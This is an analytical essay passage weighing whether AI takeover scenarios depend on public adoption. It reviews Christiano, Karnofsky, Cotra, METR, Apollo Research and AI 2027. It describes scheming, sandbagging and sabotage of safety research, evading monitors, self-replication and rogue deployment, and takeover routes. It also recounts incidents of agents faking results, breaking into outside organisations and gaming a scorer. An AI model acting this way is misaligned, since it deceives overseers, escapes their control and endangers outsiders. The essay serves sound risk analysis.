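A model might also acquire a harmful aim without any further training. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) considers a model that behaves well in testing and is not hiding anything. The company then runs many copies of it at once, on longer and more ambitious tasks than those in the tests. In rare circumstances, one copy adopts a harmful long-term aim. Other copies read what it wrote, or share a memory with it, and some adopt the aim too.

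Redwood Research argues that ambitious aims are especially likely to spread, because a model copy with such an aim benefits from getting other copies to pursue it. Traits can also spread without a plan, since models tend to continue patterns in the text they read. Redwood Research gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which for a period often referred to itself as "MechaHitler" on the social network X, as a stray trait spreading in use.

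This route might require less capability than Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the AI doesn't have to hide its aim during training and testing. The copies would still have to avoid notice while the aim spread. Redwood Research thinks this is quite unlikely with current models because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expects the risk to grow as models improve and companies give them longer-lasting memories.

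The aim is more likely to appear when there are more copies. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing it, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with 100 copies and 63% with 10,000. Whether it then spreads depends on how the copies are connected. If 20 other copies read each copy's notes, and 2% of readers adopt an aim they find there, each affected copy passes the aim to 0.4 others on average, so it soon dies out. If 200 others read the notes, the average is four, and the aim spreads. These numbers are invented, and real copies wouldn't all be equally susceptible.

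The number of customers is a poor measure of how many copies of a model are running or how connected they are. A hundred million people chatting separately use many copies, but an aim that arises in one conversation has no direct way to spread to the others. A company could run 10,000 connected agents on its own research before releasing the model to anyone. The agents may also be more connected than the company intends, as they were in the Hugging Face incident.

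Public use can still connect copies of a model, because copies that post online may read one another's posts, as could have happened with Grok. Slow adoption would reduce this contact but wouldn't stop agents from sharing notes inside the developer. Checking the model only before deployment wouldn't help with those agents either. Yet of the company reports that Redwood Research reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. Redwood Research suggests that developers keep auditing their models while they are running.

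## Where a misaligned system gets its power: assigned jobs or illegal means

Even if nobody notices that an AI system has a harmful goal, the system needs money, computers, helpers or weapons to do much damage. It can get these legally, by doing jobs that people give it, or illegally, through theft, fraud and hacking. The legal route requires people to find AI useful and trust it with work, while the illegal route depends more on how much of the world's business happens online.

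### Gaining influence by being useful

The second part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that try to expand their own influence, as a corrupt bureaucrat or a company obsessed with growth might. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an influence-seeking system performs well to gain more work and trust. Its training scores therefore look the same as those of a system that does what people want. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

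At first, these systems gain influence by making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then one fails visibly. An automated company might steal the money it manages, or a police system might seize resources to stop people from shutting it down. People deal with each case and keep using AI, because doing without it would be expensive.

Once society could no longer recover if much of its automation failed at the same time, an influence-seeking system may do better by controlling what is left after a collapse than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the failures to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction under the strain, which puts the others in stranger conditions and causes more of them to fail. He also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders issue an order, nobody carries it out, and their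 attempts to respond run into the same problem.

The essay gives no number of systems, but its scenario requires many, with authority over things people can't do without. One commenter argued that readers overlook how much force is involved, since the AI systems end up controlling or building military power that humanity can't overcome. The systems may not need a joint plan. A system that rebelled alone would probably be switched off, but a shared crisis could give many systems a reason to stop cooperating at about the same time.

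This scenario depends on widespread adoption, because a society that can still run its power stations and armies without AI can recover if its AI fails. Slow adoption might also help people spot the problem. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that AI systems are easier to understand when there are fewer of them and people put more work into each deployment. But he added that removing almost any single factor he discussed would still leave some risk.

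### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity by sheer numbers, without being much cleverer than people. He assumes that AI systems with human-like abilities want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and asks only whether they would succeed.

His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of:

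10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

These are assumptions about a model arriving around 2036, and more recent figures are lower. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, based on the computing clusters he expects by about 2027. But he also expects each copy to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, so a million copies could do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, except when they had to wait for slower software or physical events.

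This arithmetic doesn't depend on customers, because the developer already has the computers and can put the copies to work on its own research. Karnofsky expects that AI would in practice spread through the economy and perhaps operate robots and weapons, but he doesn't think the danger requires it. The copies mainly need a place to run where people can't switch them off, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or trick a company into believing that its servers are busy with profitable work. If AI already operates military equipment, they might instead defend a piece of territory, which is the only one of these options that depends on adoption.

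This scenario depends heavily on the assumption that the copies coordinate. If a tenth of them reported the plot, people would have 30 million skilled informants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated without permission, which makes some coordination easier to believe, but joining a hack is very different from joining a war. Numbers also help less with physical work. A large population of remote workers could design a weapon quickly and still wait months for a factory to build it.

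### One company and its research department

Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, tells a story in which the AI has both the numbers and a job. She argues that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing before a model could defeat humanity.
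- The companies train a model on many kinds of task, using human feedback and other measures of success, and this method eventually produces AI that can do advanced research by itself.
- The companies work hard to make models behave well day to day, but take only basic precautions against takeover.

In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Like models trained on users' ratings, Alex sometimes scores higher by misleading its judges, so it learns to pursue high scores while appearing safe. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on computer chips, robots and AI software. The copies use the internet, order materials and make payments. Their research soon moves so fast that Magma's staff can't follow it. Cotra compares the staff to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the following three centuries. The staff can see whether profits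 are rising, but they can't judge the decisions behind them.

Alex eventually makes what Bostrom called a treacherous turn and seizes control of its own rewards, or of whatever else it has come to pursue. If it tries too early and fails, Magma penalises the attempt, which may train it to wait longer before trying again.

Cotra makes those two assumptions to show what would happen if nobody did more. She doesn't claim that companies will race ahead with so few precautions. She also calls the story simplified, and expects AI to develop more gradually, with models learning over many years of use.

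The "deployment" Cotra describes is internal, since Magma runs the copies of Alex for its own research. Alex gets its authority from a single employer, in a world that AI has hardly changed. Outsiders have to buy Magma's products and build things to its designs, but buying a better battery isn't adopting AI. A survey of how many firms use AI could therefore miss almost all of Alex's influence.

### Agents that support themselves

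An AI might also gain power without anyone giving it a job. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, described a threat model called rogue replication. In this kind of rogue deployment, a model gets out of its developer's control, perhaps by copying its own weights or because someone steals them. It makes money, for example through online fraud, and uses it to get computers and run more copies of itself. The copies spread out so that shutting down one group doesn't stop the rest.

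Models have become much better at parts of this process. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, according to AISI, but a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole process.

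The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports a later test in which Palisade Research, a security research lab, had agents break into other computers and run copies of a model on them. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. However, the computers had weak defences, and Palisade told the agents which ones to attack. Closed models such as Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of an openly available model instead. To preserve itself this way, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights.

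The most quoted number from this work, 13,000 copies in 12 hours, deserves less weight. It comes from Palisade's simulator, which assumed an endless supply of targets, and the researchers call it an upper limit. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

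These tests also do not show that models would replicate without being told to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that AISI had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. Agents have since taken other illegal actions without instructions. In AISI's July 2026 test, for example, they targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

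Reviews of the evidence are cautious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed point in opposite directions. Its ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and cover models only up to mid-2025. It also excludes cases where people hand decisions to AI, so it covers little of the legal route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that a real loss of control would require AI to combine several abilities over long periods, and that this was beyond current systems. Palisade's test and the summer's break-ins came later. They make that conclusion less certain but don't refute it, because the agents involved did not have to support themselves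 for months while people tried to stop them.

### The rent

Agents that run on rented computers have to earn more than they spend. If they rent 1,000 processors at an assumed $2 an hour each, the bill is $48,000 a day, or about $17.5 million a year.

How many copies this supports depends on the model. If a processor can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second with none wasted, it can run ten copies at Karnofsky's assumed 10¹⁴ per copy. The 1,000 processors could then run 10,000 copies, and each would need to earn $4.80 a day to cover its rent. If one copy needs eight processors, they could run only 125, and each would need to earn $384 a day. Competent remote workers could easily earn $4.80 a day, and many could earn $384, but an agent that often loses access to its accounts might not earn even $4.80.

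Agents that earn more than they spend on renting processors can expand until they run out of willing customers, people to defraud or processors to rent. A million copies with one processor each would cost $17.5 billion a year. Even at ten copies per processor, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need 30 million processors and more than $500 billion a year. Fraud seems unlikely to pay for that, and an attempt to rent so many processors would attract attention. Agents could hijack computers instead of renting them, but owners may notice slow machines or higher electricity bills.

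Crime seems a plausible way to support a modest population of AI agents, but a poor way to build an enormous one. An enormous population is much easier to explain if a company that already owns the data centres chooses to run it. A population supported by crime would have to become far more efficient, obtain a very destructive weapon or recruit powerful people before it could threaten everyone.

### What slow adoption does to each route

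| | Assigned jobs | Illegal means |
|---|---|---|
| Resources needed at the start | Few, because the owner pays for the computers | A copy of the model outside its owner's control, and computers that can run it |
| People it must deal with | Employers, customers or officials who trust it with work | Victims, sellers and helpers, who needn't know that it is an AI |
| Exposure to detection | The owner can inspect it, but its work looks legitimate | Each theft or break-in may expose it, but nobody can easily inspect or switch off every copy |
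| Dependence on adoption | High for jobs across society, low for jobs at the developer | Low, provided that the economy is digitised |

As with Sable, the illegal route depends on how much business happens online, not on whether the victims have adopted AI. An AI can send a false invoice to an accounts clerk who pays invoices that arrive by email, even if her firm has never used a chatbot.

The illegal route still depends indirectly on adoption. A large model needs powerful processors, and companies install many of them because they expect demand for AI. If that demand never appeared, a misaligned system would have fewer processors to rent or hijack.

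Karnofsky thinks that a world with few AIs could be more dangerous in many ways. He imagines that people have plenty of computers but deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of them, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could hack its way to some computing power, make a few copies and find human allies, with little competition for servers. It might also earn more, since few other AIs would be offering the same work cheaply.

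This is a good argument about a world that holds back AI but keeps building computers. It is weaker if adoption is slow because customers don't want AI, since companies would then have less reason to build them. The escaped AI would also be easier to notice if few legitimate agents were opening accounts and renting servers. On the other hand, its victims would have less AI of their own to detect fraud and repair security holes. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

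In the notation of the five-link test, the threshold for the power link is that of the easier route:

*c₃(A)* = min{*c_jobs(A)*, *c_crime(A)*}

When adoption is low, people still run armies and power grids themselves, so no AI has those jobs, however capable it is. But if crime could ever yield enough power for a takeover, *c_crime(A)*, the capability an AI needs to take over that way, is finite even when adoption is low. Slow adoption would raise the capability needed without making takeover impossible. A scenario that seems to depend on adoption may therefore do so only because its author chose to have the AI gain power legally.

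### Would lawful earnings keep the peace?

If AI systems could earn money legally and keep it, they might have something to lose by rebelling. Suppose an AI values complete control of the world at 100 and a failed takeover at 0. An AI that expects lawful property worth 10 gains from an attempt only if the chance of success is above 10%. Property worth 40 raises that threshold to 40%.

But an AI can spend its earnings on computers and allies, which improve its chances of success. If property worth 10 helps raise those chances from 5% to 50%, the property no longer deters an attempt. The bargain also depends on the AI believing that people will honour it. A government could confiscate the property as soon as voters became frightened, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to act early.

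Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected any rights AI systems might have, but he doesn't expect one from systems that could defeat humanity entirely. He thinks that by default they would run the world according to their own goals. The best reply is that AI systems with different goals might need the law to protect them from one another, and many would then fear the precedent of seizing all human property. This gives people some protection as long as the systems remain divided, but Karnofsky's argument assumes they would cooperate against us.

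An AI's goals also affect how much property would be enough to keep it from rebelling. If it always wants more of something, a tenth of the world's resources may be worth only a tenth as much to it as all of them. If it has modest aims, that tenth may give it nearly everything it wants, leaving it little reason to risk a rebellion.

Slow adoption gives an AI less reason to keep the peace, because it gains less from lawful work when few people will hire it. But an early system may also have little chance of winning a conflict. If its chance is 1%, property worth 2 would be enough to deter it, and its developer could offer that much without waiting for other firms to adopt AI.

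## AI used inside the company that builds it

AI companies usually test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it, but by then their own staff may have been using it for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and used them in its own research without releasing them. All three were better than any model the public had seen, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). If a misaligned model can do serious harm at this stage, slow uptake by customers won't prevent that harm.

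### Sabotage, stolen weights and the research loop

In January 2025, METR criticised safety policies that concentrate on testing before public deployment. A powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, and METR compared it to a dangerous pathogen, which needs strong security while it is still in the laboratory. Concentrating on pre-deployment testing works for cars and children's toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. It would also suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

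METR was worried that, before a model's release, outsiders could steal its weights or employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals of its own, and might then sabotage further AI research, copy its weights to computers the company doesn't control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, before staff have started to use the model. Stopping training wouldn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights would still exist.

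Sabotage by a model might look like an ordinary research setback. Suppose a company asks a model to test a new method for detecting hidden goals. The method works, but the model reports that the results are ambiguous, and the company drops the method. The model has protected itself from detection without being deployed outside the company, and it may next be assigned to help train its successor.

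*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how a model might come to behave like this. A company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and more freedom. Then ethics reviews and legal questions delay its work, and people try to change its objective. The model quietly works around some of these obstacles, and because the research goes faster, the company in effect rewards it for doing so. The model gradually develops a lasting tendency to gather resources and avoid oversight. Eventually it schemes, meaning it covertly pursues misaligned goals while pretending to be aligned.

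The reward is the least certain step, because a company that noticed the skipped reviews could penalise the model for them. But the penalties might only teach the model to hide its shortcuts better, as happened with the factory in Christiano's story.

Stix and colleagues also describe a loop like the one Good imagined, and illustrate its speed with a short calculation. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so that after *t* years their efficiency has grown by a factor of 3^*t*. A model that does much of the research raises the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. The time needed to make a year's worth of the old progress is then given by:

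9^*t* = 3, so *t* = ½

Stix and colleagues describe going from threefold to ninefold growth a year as tripling the rate of progress. Because the growth compounds, this only doubles the speed, so a year of progress takes six months. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and a year of progress would take four months. Both calculations assume that the speed-up happens, and the evidence on whether advances in AI accelerate further AI research in this way is still unsettled.

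When AI models speed up the development of later models, the company has less time to examine each one before putting it to work on the next, and a scheming model would get a chance to shape its successors. But a model could sabotage safety research or copy itself out of the company even if the company's progress weren't accelerating.

### How much of the work AI already does

These threat models assume that the developer relies heavily on its own AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic calculated this figure itself, using its own models to rate the work.

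Other measures also suggest heavy use, but estimates of the resulting productivity gain vary. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents arrived, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the gain from the model Mythos Preview was fourfold. By the autumn, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express.

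METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, far short of 12 times. The estimate is based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. In September, Anthropic itself had reported no sustained doubling. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The gap between 12 and two probably means both that employees overestimate how much AI helps them and that faster work by individuals runs into delays elsewhere.

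Even the doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

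The gap between internal and public models makes changes in the pace of AI progress hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. That argument is much harder to defend if you include unreleased models.

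OpenAI has published more detail about which jobs its agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents succeed without help:

| Research work at OpenAI | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
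| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

So people still do much of the research or have to step in to fix it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these contradict the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He has a good case against extrapolating from benchmarks, but sabotage doesn't require an agent that can finish a day's research alone. Agents succeed most often at monitoring training runs, and an agent doing that job could do damage by failing to report something.

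These companies clearly use AI intensively. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October, at list prices. Over 20 working days that comes to $48,000, about 3,000 times what Ramp's median customer spent per employee that month. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the OpenAI figure covers only researchers and the company doesn't pay list prices for its own product. Still, a survey of ordinary firms would not find use on this scale.

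### METR's study of four companies

The most thorough outside look at this kind of risk is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise, which covered February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

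METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. As in a criminal investigation, it looked for means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence:

| | Reasons for concern | Reasons for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if the results are cheap to check | They are much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
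| Motive | On hard tasks, they routinely deceive people or exceed their permissions in order to finish, or to seem to have finished | Outside artificial scenarios, METR knows of no egregious action by an agent to gain long-term power |
| Opportunity | Monitoring varies in quality, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort | Monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes, and the best models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks |

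METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

In the test inside Anthropic, the researcher played the part of an AI, so his success shows what a capable human could do with an agent's access. The models of the time were not as good, and Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, says they were "comically bad" at key parts of the process. However, the reassurance about notes depends on models continuing to reason in text that people can read. None of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning any other way, but a future design might.

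The exercise also had limits, which METR acknowledges. Any company could withdraw at any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have announced it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR was reluctant to contest redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which has the weakest monitoring.

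These concessions make the reassuring findings less reliable than the worrying ones, because a company has more reason to remove bad news than good. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, so METR was more independent than in earlier work of this kind.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published a second report covering several companies by early December. Its autumn reviews covered only Anthropic, and some were narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on an internal Anthropic document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on much fuller access. METR agreed with Anthropic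 that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The February–March conclusions are therefore out of date and probably understate how robust rogue deployments are now. METR predicted that this robustness would increase, but nobody has since published a comparable measurement of how much it has.

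### The break-ins of 2026

METR had already collected 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents included faked results, escapes from test environments and attempted cover-ups. In the summer of 2026, agents also broke into the computers of outside organisations.

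The largest case, the attack on Hugging Face, arose during testing. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI first reported that they were trying to steal the solutions to a benchmark. METR's investigation in August gave a slightly different account, in which the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that it would accept their cheating. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how the agents divided up this research, which included the attack.

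Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. One wrote "We should obey collective", stalled for a while, and then tried an experiment that would make it fail its own task. This supports Karnofsky's assumption more strongly than cooperation alone, though the agents shared an interest in beating the test and may not have cared about anything beyond it.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. It later slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring. The victim noticed the attack before the developer did, which weakens the case for relying on developers to notice trouble first.

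The three investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but according to Mother Jones they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Anthropic's case also arose in testing. On July 30, the company disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of which dated to April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The task in such evaluations is to break into systems, so the models may have been doing what they were assigned but against the wrong targets, which would be a milder fault than cheating. Anthropic then temporarily halted its external cyber evaluations.

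In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, and within hours it paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

The break-ins show that a model can harm outsiders who have never bought it. Hugging Face had not given OpenAI's agents access to its systems, but an internet connection was enough to expose it and the organisations that Anthropic's models breached. Misaligned AI can therefore do harm on this scale before the public adopts it.

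But none of the agents seems to have been seeking lasting power. At Hugging Face they were trying to pass a test. Full success would have meant a fraudulent score and a damaged company, and the agents would presumably have had no reason to continue. The episode also doesn't fit the definition of a rogue deployment very well, because OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, though it didn't know what they were doing. No one has reported that the agents in these cases sabotaged safety research or stole their own weights, which is what METR and Apollo Research were most worried about.

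People who know the evidence well still disagree about how close this is to something worse. Cotra, who helped write METR's investigation, said that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is right that AI systems are closer to having the necessary abilities, since hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that their developer didn't recognise as its own for a week. Their motives are harder to judge, because short tests can't show whether a model that breaks rules to finish a task would develop broader goals as companies give it tasks that last for months and reward it for finishing them.

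### One very heavy user

As in the Sable story, an AI can have a misaligned goal and conceal it even if the developer has no customers. Agents used inside the company can also gain power, because they can already use the developer's computers and have access to its code and its next model.

Resistance and irreversibility need more explanation. A small rogue deployment that lasts for a week would embarrass the developer, who can usually end it by turning machines off. To become a catastrophe, it has to grow into one of the earlier scenarios. For example, the agents might escape and support themselves elsewhere, or use the research loop to produce a system as capable as Sable. These scenarios therefore tend to explain how a takeover begins in more detail than how it succeeds.

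In the notation of the five-link test, *C\*(A)* hardly changes with *A*, because *A* counts only outside use. It does depend on how much the developer uses its own AI. Suppose that engineers once read every change to the company's code, and that agents now write eight times as much while the engineers read no faster. They can then read one change in eight. If an agent hides sabotage in five separate changes, the chance that the engineers read none of them is:

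(7/8)⁵ ≈ 51%

When engineers read every change, it was zero. A real company would have other AI systems check the changes that engineers don't read, and engineers may not recognise sabotage in the changes they do read. But an agent of the same ability can hide sabotage more easily when the company uses AI more heavily. A developer that hardly used its own models would be much safer from this kind of scenario, however capable the models were.

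These scenarios need only one organisation to adopt AI, but it has to use AI very intensively and trust it with important work. The developer is the organisation least likely to adopt AI slowly, because it has the best models before anyone else, employs people who know how to use them, and gains an advantage over its rivals if the models speed up its research.

Weak customer demand would free processors for a developer's own agents in the short run, though it would eventually leave the developer with less money to buy processors. A developer may also choose to limit outside use. Stix and colleagues expect developers to have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves.

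## Race scenarios in which rapid deployment follows capability

*AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines heavy use of AI inside one company with an arms race between the United States and China. By the end of the story, AI runs factories and armies, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. The scenario depends on widespread adoption only if adoption comes before humans lose control, because slow adoption can't prevent a loss of control that has already happened.

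The story has two endings. The authors wrote the one described here, in which the race continues, because it seemed the most plausible to them. They are not confident in the dates. At publication, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median estimate was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

### From a stolen model to extinction

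Early in 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. It cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to focus on using AI for its own research. China soon steals the model's weights for DeepCent, its leading AI company. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain then uses 200,000 copies of Agent-3 to write code, and its algorithms improve four times as fast.

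The next model, Agent-4, has goals its developers didn't intend, and it sabotages the safety research most likely to expose it. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses as a monitor, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally.

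Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but the president agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that there is no reason to stop while America is winning. AI then spreads quickly:

| Date | Who uses the most capable AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain | The company gives Agent-5 more autonomy |
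| December 2027 | Senior politicians, officials and military leaders | They talk to it for hours a day and come to depend on its advice |
| 2028 | The public, the military and new industrial zones | AI directs the building of factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2029 | Both countries, under a peace deal | They adopt a joint successor that secretly serves the two misaligned AIs |
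| 2030 | Almost the whole economy | The AI releases biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors |

### Who has to use AI before control is lost?

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. The public gets Agent-5 about six months later, so wide adoption comes after the loss of control. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise concludes from the story that people have to intervene before that December and that 2030 is far too late.

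A few people do have to adopt Agent-5 earlier, though. In December, it might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself useful to those who could order a shutdown. Deployment to company managers and senior officials therefore helps cause the loss of control, even though they are a tiny fraction of the population.

The AI uses its deployment in the military and in factories to complete the takeover. This deployment gives it weapons, and robots to replace the people it kills. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

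Much of what ordinary people see follows from decisions already made. They lose their jobs, receive a generous basic income and get new medicines every week. A survey would record an enormous rise in AI adoption in 2028, several months after the decisions that mattered. The prosperity also helps the AI, since contented people have less reason to resist.

In the scenario's 2028, the AI's control still depends on human cooperation. It needs human workers to build its factories, and it instructs them through smartphones and special glasses. They could stop work, but in the scenario nobody organises this, because leaders trust the AI and most people are doing well. This is a prediction about what people will choose to do, so it is less certain than a claim that they would be physically unable to resist.

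### Why today's slow adopters might not matter

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI is deployed, while its critics focus on the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Language models are general enough to fit into existing work, much as a new assistant would.

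In the group's scenario, most of the danger also comes from only three kinds of adopter: AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated and already know how to use the technology. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies well before the scenario's late-2026 date.

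Rivalry gives each government another reason to deploy AI quickly. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, so they overcome their discomfort with taking humans out of decisions. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligent AI to help remove obstacles to its own spread, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

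The figures are better evidence of frequent use than of delegation. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still chooses the treatment, and a defence contract doesn't show what the AI is allowed to decide. The argument about red tape is harder to test because it concerns AI far better at politics than any that exists. Surveys showing that firms adopt today's AI slowly are therefore weak evidence against that argument.

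Factories are the hardest part of the argument, and the group accepts that industry has more barriers. Its scenario suggests that a robot economy might double in size every year. If it began at 1% of the size of the human economy, and the human economy didn't grow, it would need this long to catch up:

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years

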